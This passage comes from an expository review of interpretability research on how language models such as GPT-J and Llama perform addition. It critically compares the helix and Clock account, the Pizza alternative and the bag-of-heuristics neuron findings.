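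Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, object that the main findings come from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic, and that Fourier features are only part of a more complex mechanism. The GPT-2-small experiment strengthens the first objection, because that model learned to add accurately when trained on addition from pretrained embeddings and otherwise random weights. Fine-tuning could likewise have built much of GPT-2-XL's addition procedure, even though its representation of numbers came from pretraining.

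Nikankin and colleagues therefore studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 without fine-tuning. They patched one MLP layer or attention head at a time. In Llama 3 8B, MLPs affected the answer more than attention heads did. Very few heads mattered, and each copied information from one earlier position to the last position.

They also trained linear probes to read the answer at every layer and position of Llama 3 8B. The probes succeeded only at the final token, from layer 16 onwards. All the components that matter for arithmetic there are MLPs, so in this model the MLPs seem to produce the whole answer, including its last digit, while attention mostly moves the inputs to that token.

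Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly conclude that in GPT-J, attention heads mainly move the two numbers to the final token and MLPs build the sum. Their interventions on the number helix in models without fine-tuning also support the claim that periodic features causally affect the answer, so that part of the GPT-2 result does not depend on fine-tuning. The proposed split between MLPs and attention has less support. Fine-tuning may explain this, but the models and prompts also differ, and filtering all attention outputs measures something different from patching one head at a time.

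## Interventions on the number helix in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

Zhou and colleagues deleted waves from a model that they had fine-tuned on addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B without fine-tuning them. To test the more specific claim that these models represent numbers as helices, they replaced the models' number vectors with vectors calculated from the helix formula and measured how much of the ability to add survived. In GPT-J, they then tried to trace how the helices for two inputs become a helix for the answer.

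The test set contained all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models did significantly worse with the bare prompt "a+b=", so Kantamneni and Tegmark put "Output ONLY a number." in front of it for GPT-J and Pythia, and a line introducing a correct addition problem for Llama. With these prompts, GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three were least accurate on large numbers.

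Although Llama was best at the task, Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on GPT-J because its MLPs are simpler. A neuron in GPT-J passes one weighted sum through a nonlinear function, while a neuron in Llama's gated MLPs multiplies two values computed separately from the residual stream. Their most detailed evidence for the Clock therefore comes from a model that gets one sum in five wrong, though the patching experiments used only problems that the model could solve.

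### Patching in a fitted helix

Suppose the "clean" prompt is 27+15=, with the answer 42, and the "corrupted" prompt is 61+15=. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on the clean prompt and stored the vector at the 27. They then ran it on the corrupted prompt, replaced the vector at the 61 with some version of the stored vector, and measured how far the logit of 42 rose. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of prompts and repeated the test at every layer. They compared five versions of the vector, where k is the number of periods in the helix:

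- the full activation, exactly as stored
- its first 2k + 1 principal components
- the helix, calculated from the formula for the number 27
- the circles alone, without the helix's linear term
- a polynomial in a, with powers up to 2k + 1

The researchers tried fits with k periods, for k from one to four, and kept the combination of periods with the largest average effect for each k. The helix did best of the four approximations, closely followed by the circles alone. With all four periods, both clearly beat PCA and came close to the effect of the full activation. The fits also worked at the token for b. In Pythia and Llama, the helix and the circles beat the other approximations for most values of k.

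The baseline, a ninth-degree polynomial, can fit a line and a single turn of the period-100 circle almost perfectly, but it can't fit the period-10 wave, which rises and falls ten times between 0 and 99. At the best layer, the polynomial raised the right answer's logit by 3.09, while the helix raised it by 7.21. Most of that gap must come from periods 2, 5 and 10, so it is strong evidence for the short periods but not for the period of 100.

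The circles alone scored 6.83, which Kantamneni and Tegmark take as a sign that addition mainly uses the Fourier features. But the sine of period 100 can replace much of the line, so this result doesn't show that GPT-J can add without a record of size.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also ran a deletion test, which the calendar experiments lacked, by removing only the helix's directions from the vector at a. GPT-J's performance fell about as much as when they removed the whole vector, so the helix appears to be necessary for addition as well as nearly sufficient. Deleting the first nine principal components would be a good comparison, because those directions also hold much of the information that distinguishes numbers.

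The patching score is limited because it measures the rise in only one answer's logit. A vector that conveyed only the last digit of 27 would raise the logit of 42, but also those of 32 and 52. The control with shuffled numbers, which had no meaningful effect, makes a general rise in all logits unlikely but doesn't rule out this narrower problem. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed neurons from GPT-J, they saw that such scores can mislead. Removing some neurons improved the average logit score but made the answers less accurate, so they used accuracy to decide how many to keep.

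### Where the helix falls short of PCA

Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the same approximations into GPT-J on five other tasks to test whether the helix captures everything in the model's number vectors. GPT-J's accuracy on these tasks ranged from 80% to 98%. For each task, the table gives the largest rise in the correct answer's logit from patching in the full activation at any layer, and each approximation's best result as a percentage of that rise.

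| Task | Rise with full activation | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 7.86 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

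PCA outperformed the helix on division, multiplication and the equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the number vectors may contain structure that the helix leaves out, but they remain confident that GPT-J uses the helix for addition.

The equation gives the most surprising result of the three, because its answer is simply a, yet the helix recovered only 68% of the full effect, compared with 86% for addition. If the helix fully encoded a number, it should do at least as well when the model only has to repeat that number. GPT-J may also represent the token's identity separately from its numerical value and use that representation for copying.

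On division, the helix and the polynomial tied at 83%, so the short periods gave the helix no advantage over a smooth curve. That makes sense, since dividing by 5 and rounding down depends mostly on a number's size. On parity, even the full activation raised the correct answer's logit by only 0.98, so the approximations are hard to rank.

### How GPT-J gets from two helices to a third

GPT-J produces its answer at the last token, the equals sign. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the vectors there as a sum of three helices, one each for a, b and a + b. At some layers, the helix for a + b alone, with nine functions, restored the right answer better than 27 principal components did. They propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

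1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move these helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, with some help from attention heads.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few heads convert that helix into logits.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" finds the important components by patching one at a time and measuring its total effect on the correct answer's logit. It then uses path patching to split this total into a direct effect, which reaches the logits without passing through later components, and an indirect effect, which is the rest. A component that mostly computes the sum should have a large indirect effect, and one that mostly converts the sum into logits should have a large direct effect.

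GPT-J has 448 attention heads. Patching the best 17 together gave 80% of the effect of patching them all, and Kantamneni and Tegmark rounded up to 20 heads, which gave 83.9%. They sorted these heads by the share of each head's effect that was direct and by which helices could stand in for its output:

- Eleven heads carry the helices for a and b. They attend to the two input tokens, and mainly the MLPs use their output.
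- Five heads, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, take the helix for a + b from earlier MLPs and write it to the logits.
- Four mixed heads, in layers 15 to 18, carry all three helices.

To check this sorting, they replaced each head's output with only the helices that its group should carry, and blocked the last-token readout heads from affecting later components. This preserved almost 80% of the 20 heads' effect. When they allowed no mixed heads, 70% remained. Only the four mixed heads could be helping to compute the sum, so the MLPs must do most of that computation.

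Patching eleven of the 28 MLPs (14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) gave 95% of the effect of patching all of them. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the helix for a + b replaced the MLP's output increasingly well, and most of the effect was indirect. From MLP 19 onwards, the fit got worse and more of the effect went directly to the logits. This change at layer 19 is the main evidence for separate building and reading stages.

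### The neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each of GPT-J's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, because patching them separately would have taken too long. They kept the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimates, about 1% of the total, and fixed all the others at their average values. GPT-J still solved 80% of the prompts. Almost three-quarters of the chosen neurons were in the eleven important MLPs.

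They then examined each neuron's preactivation, the weighted sum that it receives before the nonlinear function. As a function of a and b, they modelled it as

N(a, b) = Σₜ [ cₜ·t + Σ_T c_{T,t} · cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T) ],

where t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, and T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. The c and d values are free parameters, 27 in all for each neuron. A grid of 10,000 sums is far too large for 27 parameters to fit by chance.

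When Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted preactivations into the model and kept the other neurons at their averages, they recovered about 75% of the performance that the real preactivations gave. The fits tended to be best for the neurons with the largest effects. In MLPs 14 to 18, the fits relied mainly on the terms in a and b, while the fits for neurons in later MLPs relied more on the terms in a + b. This matches the two stages that the MLP outputs suggested.

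The neurons provide some new evidence on whether the period of 100 is real. Kantamneni and Tegmark computed the Fourier spectrum of each neuron's preactivation as a function of a + b and found that the most common periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100. The answers run from 0 to 198, so they cover almost two turns of a period-100 circle, whereas the inputs cover only one. If a neuron only tracked the size of the answer, its strongest Fourier component should have a period near 200. A peak at 100 suggests that some neurons respond to the answer modulo 100.

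### Errors of exactly ten

GPT-J's errors give evidence about the final step. When its answer was wrong, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered two explanations. GPT-J might fail to carry a ten while computing the sum, or it might compute the right sum but read it out incorrectly.

A forgotten carry makes an answer 10 too low, and it can happen only when the last digits add up to at least 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency for errors of −10 to occur in such sums and rejected forgotten carries as the explanation. A non-significant result doesn't rule out forgotten carries, but they couldn't explain the many answers that were 10 too high.

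They therefore examined how neurons affect the output logits. The 693 neurons with the largest direct effects raised and lowered the logits of candidate answers in periodic patterns, often with the same period as the strongest a + b term in the neuron's preactivation. Some patterns had a period of 200, which may help separate answers below 100 from those above. In the model's final logits, the most common dominant period was 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also scored highly. The logits usually fell as the candidate answers grew, which favours the lower of these two numbers and explains why errors of −10 were more common than errors of +10.

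A readout like the toy network's should produce this pattern in ordinary addition, but the resemblance is only partial. A sum of cosines described the toy network's logits almost completely, while Kantamneni and Tegmark call the effects of GPT-J's individual neurons "complex and not well modeled by simple trigonometric functions".

The errors also can't show which method of addition was used, because any method that left the answer in the same periodic code could lead to the same misreading.

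### Does GPT-J run the Clock?

Kantamneni and Tegmark's argument for the name depends on three premises:

1. GPT-J represents a and b as helices and uses them to add.
2. It produces a helix for a + b and uses that helix to answer.
3. A model that produces this helix is running the Clock.

Patching and deletion both provide good evidence for helices at the inputs, with held-out numbers and shuffled order as reasonable controls. The shape at period 100 is still uncertain, but the argument would still hold if the models encoded the tens differently.

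The evidence for a helix at the output is also good, at least in GPT-J, but it is less informative about how the model computes the answer. A model that represents 42 as a helix will probably hold a similar helix when it is about to answer "42", however it found the answer. In the calendar arithmetic that Feucht and colleagues studied in Llama, for example, the circle of answers appeared only after the model had combined its inputs by other means.

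The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that "the crux of the Clock algorithm is computing the answer helix for a+b", and they treat the presence of that helix as compelling evidence for the Clock in all three models. Computing the helix is the crux of the Clock in the loose sense, but not in the strict sense, which requires the model to multiply sines and cosines.

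Parity is the simplest case. On the helix's circle of period 2, even numbers are at 1 and odd numbers at −1. The sine terms are zero, so the trigonometric identity reduces to multiplying the two values:

- two even numbers give 1 × 1 = 1, which is even
- two odd numbers give (−1) × (−1) = 1, which is even
- one of each gives 1 × (−1) = −1, which is odd

A model could instead average the two values, take the absolute value, double it and subtract 1. The averages are 1, −1 and 0, so the results are again 1, 1 and −1. A memorised table with four entries would also give these results. Because the three methods agree on every input, researchers can't distinguish them by testing the finished parity code and have to look at the step in between.

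The neuron analysis comes closest to showing how GPT-J adds the two numbers. The neurons' periodic preactivations make it unlikely that the model mainly memorises individual sums, since a neuron dedicated to 27 + 15 would not be expected to respond to 37 + 45 as well. But Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to the neurons and the outputs of whole MLPs, not the operation between them. Periodic preactivations don't identify that operation, because a neuron that detects a last digit of 7 would have them too.

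### A Pizza-like alternative

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say the two toy algorithms differ in that the Clock multiplies components of the two inputs' embeddings, while the Pizza only adds the embeddings.

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits, the neurons that build the sum mostly receive a wave in a plus a wave in b. When the two waves have equal strength and no phase shift, their sum is

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 · cos(w(a+b)/2) · cos(w(a−b)/2).

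The last factor makes the Pizza algorithm work poorly for inputs on opposite sides of a circle. In single neurons, GPT-J's fitted preactivations therefore look more like the Pizza than the strict Clock.

This resemblance doesn't prove that GPT-J runs the Pizza algorithm. The neurons' nonlinear function can create products from a sum of waves, and many neurons with different phases could together cancel the dependence on a − b. The mixed attention heads might also multiply some information before it reaches the MLPs.

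The test that Zhong and colleagues used on toy networks would help distinguish the Clock from the Pizza algorithm in GPT-J. Both 25 + 26 and 23 + 28 equal 51, but on the period-10 circle, 25 and 26 are neighbours, while 23 and 28 are opposite each other. The Clock should produce an equally strong period-10 wave for both sums. In the pure Pizza formula, the wave has 95% of its full strength for 25 + 26 and vanishes for 23 + 28. Researchers would have to measure the wave itself, because GPT-J might still compute the last digit using its other circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not report this comparison.

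Even if GPT-J doesn't use the strict Clock algorithm, it could still add much as toy networks do. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, toy networks don't learn the strict Clock either, and "Clock" would be a poor description of both.

### The authors' replies

Kantamneni and Tegmark hypothesize that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities, but they say they couldn't isolate that computation, and they note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate it in the toy network either. They don't find this surprising, since a model could implement the details in many ways. As an example, they cite Yip and colleagues (2024), who found that the MLPs in Pizza networks approximate an integral to get from cos(w(a+b)/2) to cos(w(a+b)). They also say that the Clock might be one of several methods that a model uses together.

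Subhash Kantamneni's Alignment Forum post explains the name by comparing the step from two helices to a third with adding angles on a clock face. He describes the step as conceptually similar to going from cos(a) and cos(b) to cos(a+b), and calls it "roughly the same algorithm" as the one in a one-layer transformer. This is a fair description of what the MLPs receive and produce.

Nanda and colleagues had much more complete evidence about their network than anyone has about GPT-J, and other researchers still disputed how it computed the sum. That dispute is a good reason to separate the claim that GPT-J adds in a helical code, which the experiments support, from the claim that it multiplies sines and cosines, which they don't test.

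### Why not add along a line?

Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models add using circles, which seem unnecessarily complicated for a linear operation, because circles help with error correction. This fits the poor results they got from adding along GPT-J's number line. They compare the circles with decimal digits, which are also periodic and which people prefer to slide rules for exact work. A small error in position ruins an answer read from a long ruler, but it does little harm on a circle with only ten widely spaced positions.

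The conjecture explains why circles would be useful to a model with an imprecise number line, but not why the line is imprecise. The GPT-2-XL architecture apparently learned a much more precise code for size when Zhou and colleagues trained it on addition alone. GPT-J learned from general text, where exact sums are only a small part of what it had to predict, so a line that accurate may not have improved its predictions much.

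Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested only one way of using the line. They fitted it to number vectors after the first layer, and later layers could in principle refine the estimate. They call the result preliminary.

### The weaker result in Llama

In Llama, the helix at the input worked well, but the helix for a + b at the last token was what Subhash Kantamneni called a "considerably worse fit". This matters because Llama is by far the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified or additional algorithms. They suspect its gated MLPs are the reason but didn't investigate further. They also note that Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B with activation patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

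If anything, the strict Clock should be easier to implement in Llama than in GPT-J, so Llama's gated MLPs are an odd reason to expect less of it. The Clock's trigonometric identities require products, and a gated neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream directly. Feucht and colleagues later found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that combine the two inputs by such multiplication.

The choice of periods may be part of the problem. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on the last token of addition prompts and reliably recovered the sum at periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The helix has no circles of period 20 or 50, so it would miss any information that Llama encodes at those periods. Refitting the helix with these two periods added would be an easy way to test this explanation.

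Their study is also a partial replication, because it used a different method to find periodic codes for the sum in one of the same models. They nevertheless criticize the earlier work, listing it among studies that focused on the geometry of representations and did not show how models implement those shapes or use them in computation. The criticism is right about implementation but too harsh about use, because patching or deleting GPT-J's helix changes its ability to add. Their own interventions were also limited, since they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the team work, acknowledges this and calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

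Other researchers have adopted the helix more readily than the Clock. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how information about a sum develops from layer to layer, counts Kantamneni and Tegmark's work as evidence that models use algorithms rather than heuristics, but says only that the models are "proposed to use" the Clock. *Close enough?* (2026), which investigates multiplication errors, cites the same work for the helical representation of numbers and doesn't mention the Clock when summarizing it.

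## Heuristic neurons as a rival account of arithmetic

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched GPT-J's attention and MLP outputs one at a time to find out where the model does arithmetic. They found that attention carries the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLPs around layers 19 and 20 add information about the result. Patching those MLPs had much less effect when the two prompts used for patching had the same answer, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18.

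Nikankin and colleagues then studied the individual neurons in such MLPs, in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that these models do arithmetic by combining the effects of many neurons rather than by following a single procedure. Each of these neurons responds to a simple numerical pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the logits of answers that fit it. They call this collection a bag of heuristics and place it between an algorithm and a memorised table of answers.

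### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

The prompts had four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =", and covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, mostly with numbers up to 300. Nikankin and colleagues kept only the problems that a model answered correctly. Llama 3 8B, their main subject, got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right. GPT-J got 23% and 9%, so its subtraction results apply only to a small minority of problems.

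They first looked for the circuit, the smallest set of components that does most of the work. Suppose that r is the answer to one prompt and r′ the answer to another. They patched a component's activation from the second prompt into a run on the first and calculated its effect with the measure that Stolfo and colleagues had used:

E = ½ · [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ],

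where P is the probability before the patch and P\* the probability after it. The effect is large if the patch makes r′ more likely or r less likely.

In Llama 3 8B, the circuit contained the MLPs and six attention heads for each operation except multiplication, which needed 20 heads. To test it, Nikankin and colleagues replaced every component outside the circuit with its average activation. They divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, which gives a value NL of 1 when the model answers correctly. The circuit's faithfulness is

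F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. The average over the four operations was 0.96.

A circuit with 96% faithfulness can get fewer than 96% of the answers right. Suppose that NL(nothing) is 0.5 and NL(circuit) is 0.98. Faithfulness is then 0.96, but the right answer's logit is 2% below the highest one, so the model gives a wrong answer. Experiments that count right answers are better evidence.

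In the circuit's MLPs from layer 16 onwards, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. The total was 3,200 neurons for each operation. Roughly 45% of these were unique to their operation, so Nikankin and colleagues analysed the four operations separately.

### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. They also applied the logit lens to the neuron's output vector, the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, to see which numbers it promotes.

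Some neurons respond to a pattern that involves both inputs and favour the answers that go with it. The paper calls these direct heuristics. Others respond to one input alone, and their output vectors often carry information for later layers instead of favouring relevant answers. These are indirect heuristics. By inspecting the grids, the team defined five types of pattern:

- **Range.** An input or the result falls within an interval. One neuron in layer 31 responds to sums of about 240 to 270, and the ten numbers it favours most are 250 to 259.
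- **Modulo.** An input or the result leaves a certain remainder. For example, a neuron in layer 17 responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.
- **Digit pattern.** An input or the result has certain digits in certain places, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- **Identical operands.** The two inputs are equal. In subtraction, such a neuron favours 0.
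- **Multiple results.** The neuron favours two to four unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. The team used this type only for division.

The first layer already has neurons with simpler patterns, which respond to a number at its own token. One fires for numbers above 100, another for numbers that end in 8, and a third for numbers near 17 or 170. Later neurons could build their patterns from these.

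### How separate patterns could produce 158

The problem 226 − 68 = 158 fits many heuristics. For instance, its first number is even, and its result lies between 150 and 180, a range that one neuron in layer 24 responds to. Nikankin and colleagues argue that each neuron whose heuristic fits the problem slightly raises the logit of 158, and that these increases add up.

In a simplified example, there are four direct heuristics, and each adds one point to every answer that fits its pattern.

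| Answer | From 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Tens digit 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only 158 gets four points, so it wins even though no single heuristic identifies it. The order of the heuristics doesn't matter. But if the heuristic for even results failed, 158 would tie with 153, so a reliable model would need many overlapping heuristics.

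### Matching a neuron to a heuristic

Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic procedure to label the neurons. For a direct heuristic, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", it works as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of inputs. This gives a grid A.
2. Use the logit lens to find how much the neuron's output vector favours each possible answer. Enter the value for each pair's correct answer in a second grid, L.
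3. Multiply A and L cell by cell. The product shows how much the neuron raises the right answer's logit on each problem.
4. Count the problems that fit the heuristic. Call this number k.
5. Take the k problems with the highest values in the product and calculate the share of them that fit the heuristic.

If this share is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label. For an indirect heuristic, the procedure skips L and uses the activations alone. A neuron can have several labels. In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation got at least one label, and the team could not identify a pattern in the rest.

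### What happens without the heuristics

If the labels describe what the neurons do, removing the neurons for one heuristic should mainly lower accuracy on problems that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by setting all the neurons with a given label to zero. They measured accuracy on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not. The model had solved all 200 beforehand.

Accuracy on the matching problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on the other problems fell less. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why the model still solved most of the matching problems: some neurons do not fire for every problem that fits their label, and each problem fits several heuristics, so the remaining heuristics can make up for the missing one.

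They therefore ran a second test that started from the problem. For 226 − 68, for example, they would list the heuristics that the inputs and the result satisfy, then remove the neurons with the highest matching scores for those heuristics. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose heuristics did not fit the problem. The effect appeared in all four models and was stronger in the two Llama models.

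These tests show that the labels help predict which neurons matter for which problems, but they are weaker evidence about how the model computes an answer. A neuron counts as a direct heuristic because it raises the right answer's logit on a group of problems, so removing it should reduce accuracy on those problems whether it works independently or as part of a larger procedure.

### Wrong answers

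Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the bag of heuristics sometimes fails. They compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of matching neurons does not seem to explain the errors.

The other possibility was that the matching neurons were too weak, either because they did not fire when they should have or because their output vectors barely favoured the right answer. Their total contribution to the right answer's logit was only slightly lower on the failed problems, which leaves much of the failure unexplained. The difference also isn't evidence against the model using an algorithm, because a model that ran one imprecisely would sometimes produce a weak signal for the right answer too.

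### No change of mechanism during training

The toy network of Nanda and colleagues memorised its training pairs before it relied on circles. To see whether a language model goes through a similar change, Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. They started with the final version, from step 143,000, and went back 10,000 steps at a time to the version from step 23,000, the earliest they judged good at arithmetic.

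The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each earlier stage, some neurons already had their final label, and their share grew steadily. On average, these neurons made 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution at each stage. Other heuristics were temporary and mattered less.

The team also repeated the problem-based removals at every stage, and removing 25 matching neurons per layer always reduced accuracy to nearly zero. There was therefore no sign of a separate mechanism that could take over. A different mechanism may still have existed before step 23,000. The final Pythia is also a poor example of a model that can do arithmetic, since it got only 30% of these additions and 4% of the subtractions right.

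### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

A heuristic neuron might respond to the numbers in a problem or only to a familiar format. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) presents the same problems as symbols, Python code and short word problems. It tests Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama 3.2 models, and searches for the most important neurons in each format separately.

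The lists overlapped most when they contained only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. When the team kept only the neurons shared by all three lists active in the later MLPs, faithfulness on addition and subtraction approached that of the full model, with lists of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons quickly lowered faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The attention heads and earlier layers remained intact, so the shared neurons are not sufficient for arithmetic by themselves.

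Models often solve a problem in one format but not in another. Llama 3 8B, for instance, got 97% of multiplications right when they were written as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems. Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model had solved as code or words but failed as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions when the shared neurons came from lists of about 50 per layer, and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

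Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures come mostly from its activation. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Neurons in the last layers already carry the answer, so copying them can transfer it even if something went wrong earlier, such as attention failing to bring the right numbers to the last token. Copying only the neurons in layers 16 to 18 would be a stricter test, because linear probes first recovered the answer more than half the time at layer 19.

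The labels were less consistent across formats than the neurons were. Using the matching procedure of Nikankin and colleagues, the team labelled the shared neurons of Llama 3 8B separately in each format. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats. This is much more than chance, and partial agreement was higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the types assigned in two formats, where 1 means identical. Still, a neuron that does the same job in every format should get the same label in each, so the labels may capture only part of what the neurons do.

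### How informative are the labels?

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories by hand and that people tend to find patterns they already understand. Some of their examples fit the categories awkwardly. One subtraction neuron has the label "multiple of 8", but the ten answers it favours most are all multiples of 16. An addition neuron has two labels, one for results with a tens digit of 6 and one for results that end in 64, but the ten answers it favours most end in 63 or 64.

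The threshold of 0.6 is also much easier to reach for some labels than for others. In subtraction problems with inputs from 0 to 300 and no negative results, the second number is between 0 and 100 in 56% of cases. A neuron that fired at random would score about 0.56 for that label, and one that fired slightly more often for small numbers could pass the threshold. By contrast, only about 1% of additions have a result that ends in 64, so a score of 0.6 for that label is strong evidence. The 91% figure combines both kinds of label. Applying the same procedure to neurons that have no effect on arithmetic would show how many labels arise by chance.

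The procedure misses most neurons when the categories are narrower. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, identified the 320 neurons in Llama 3 8B with the largest effects on addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons made no difference. When the researchers used only labels for a single digit of the result, such as "the units digit is 6", just 66 of the 320 neurons reached the threshold for any label.

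Yet when Du and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of all 320 neurons, it identified each digit of the result more than 90% of the time. The digits are therefore easy to read from the neurons as a group, even though most of the individual neurons do not fit a digit label. Labelling neurons one at a time can miss information spread across many of them.

A more basic problem is that many labels describe only the result of a calculation. Nearly four in five of the labels that Naganna and colleagues gave to the shared addition neurons in Llama 3 8B for symbolic problems were of this kind. When the label is a range, the neuron's response is fairly easy to explain, because a neuron could estimate the size of a result from a weighted sum of the two inputs' sizes. But to respond whenever a − b is a multiple of 8, a neuron needs the outcome of a subtraction modulo 8, which is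 close to the problem that the toy networks were trained to solve. The label shows that the model has this outcome but not how the model computed it. Simpler heuristics for each input might supply it. Periodic codes might also supply it, and then the heuristic and Fourier accounts would be compatible.

### Is there order among the votes?

Even a network that uses an algorithm can look like a bag of heuristics when researchers study one neuron at a time. Someone who individually labelled the noisy neurons in He and colleagues' toy networks would find that each responds most strongly to certain remainders. Those labels would be correct, but the trigonometric algorithm would be visible only in how the neurons combine.

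Du and colleagues' experiments suggest that Llama's heuristic neurons have some order of this kind. The researchers used their classifier to rank the neurons by importance for each digit. To change a units digit from 6 to 7, for example, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and set the top 50 neurons for 7 to their average activation on problems whose result ends in 7. This produced the intended digit in 81.4% of cases. The method worked in 68.1% of cases for the tens digit but only 39.0% for the hundreds digit, even with 100 neurons.

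For the units digit, success depended on which digits were involved. Changing a 0 to a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time, while changing a 9 to a 0 worked 99.4%. The digits 9 and 0 are at opposite ends of the usual order but would be neighbours on a ring. Averaging the published results by distance around a ring of ten digits gives a clear pattern.

| Steps between the two digits on the ring | Average success |
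|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 62% |

Distant digits were harder to exchange than neighbouring ones, which there would be no reason to expect if the ten digit detectors were unrelated. In Llama 3.2 3B, the method worked less well overall, but its average success rate still fell from 57% for neighbours to 40% for opposite digits. Du and colleagues noticed this pattern and suggested a link to the helical number code, but left it for future work.

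Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose a different organisation, with a separate group of neurons for each digit of the result. For each digit position, they selected the neurons whose activations best distinguished problems by the two digits being added there. They then patched one group at a time. For example, they ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, with only the units digit changed.

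Across 200 pairs of additions, patching produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The groups of neurons were far larger than those of Nikankin and colleagues. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups. The main experiments also used only additions without a carry, in which each digit of the result depends only on the two digits above it.

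Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of these digit groups. In a small exploratory study, they found a neuron for even results in the units group and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. This agreement is partly automatic, because a neuron that responds to evenness distinguishes problems by their units digits and so qualifies for the units group. The patching results are better evidence that the neurons are partly organised by digit, though they do not show how each group adds its two digits.

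Feucht and colleagues found more direct evidence in a much smaller set of 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons divide into separate clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for one Fourier feature.

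## The addition neurons Llama reuses for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues found the 28 neurons while studying calendar questions. A toy network trained on addition modulo 113 adds on circles that close after 113 numbers, which suggests that a language model would add months modulo 12. To find the month six months after August, it would start at August on a circle of months and go halfway round to February. Llama 3.1 8B has this circle, but it instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, as it would for "6+8=", and converts 14 to February in later layers.

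### Errors past the end of the cycle

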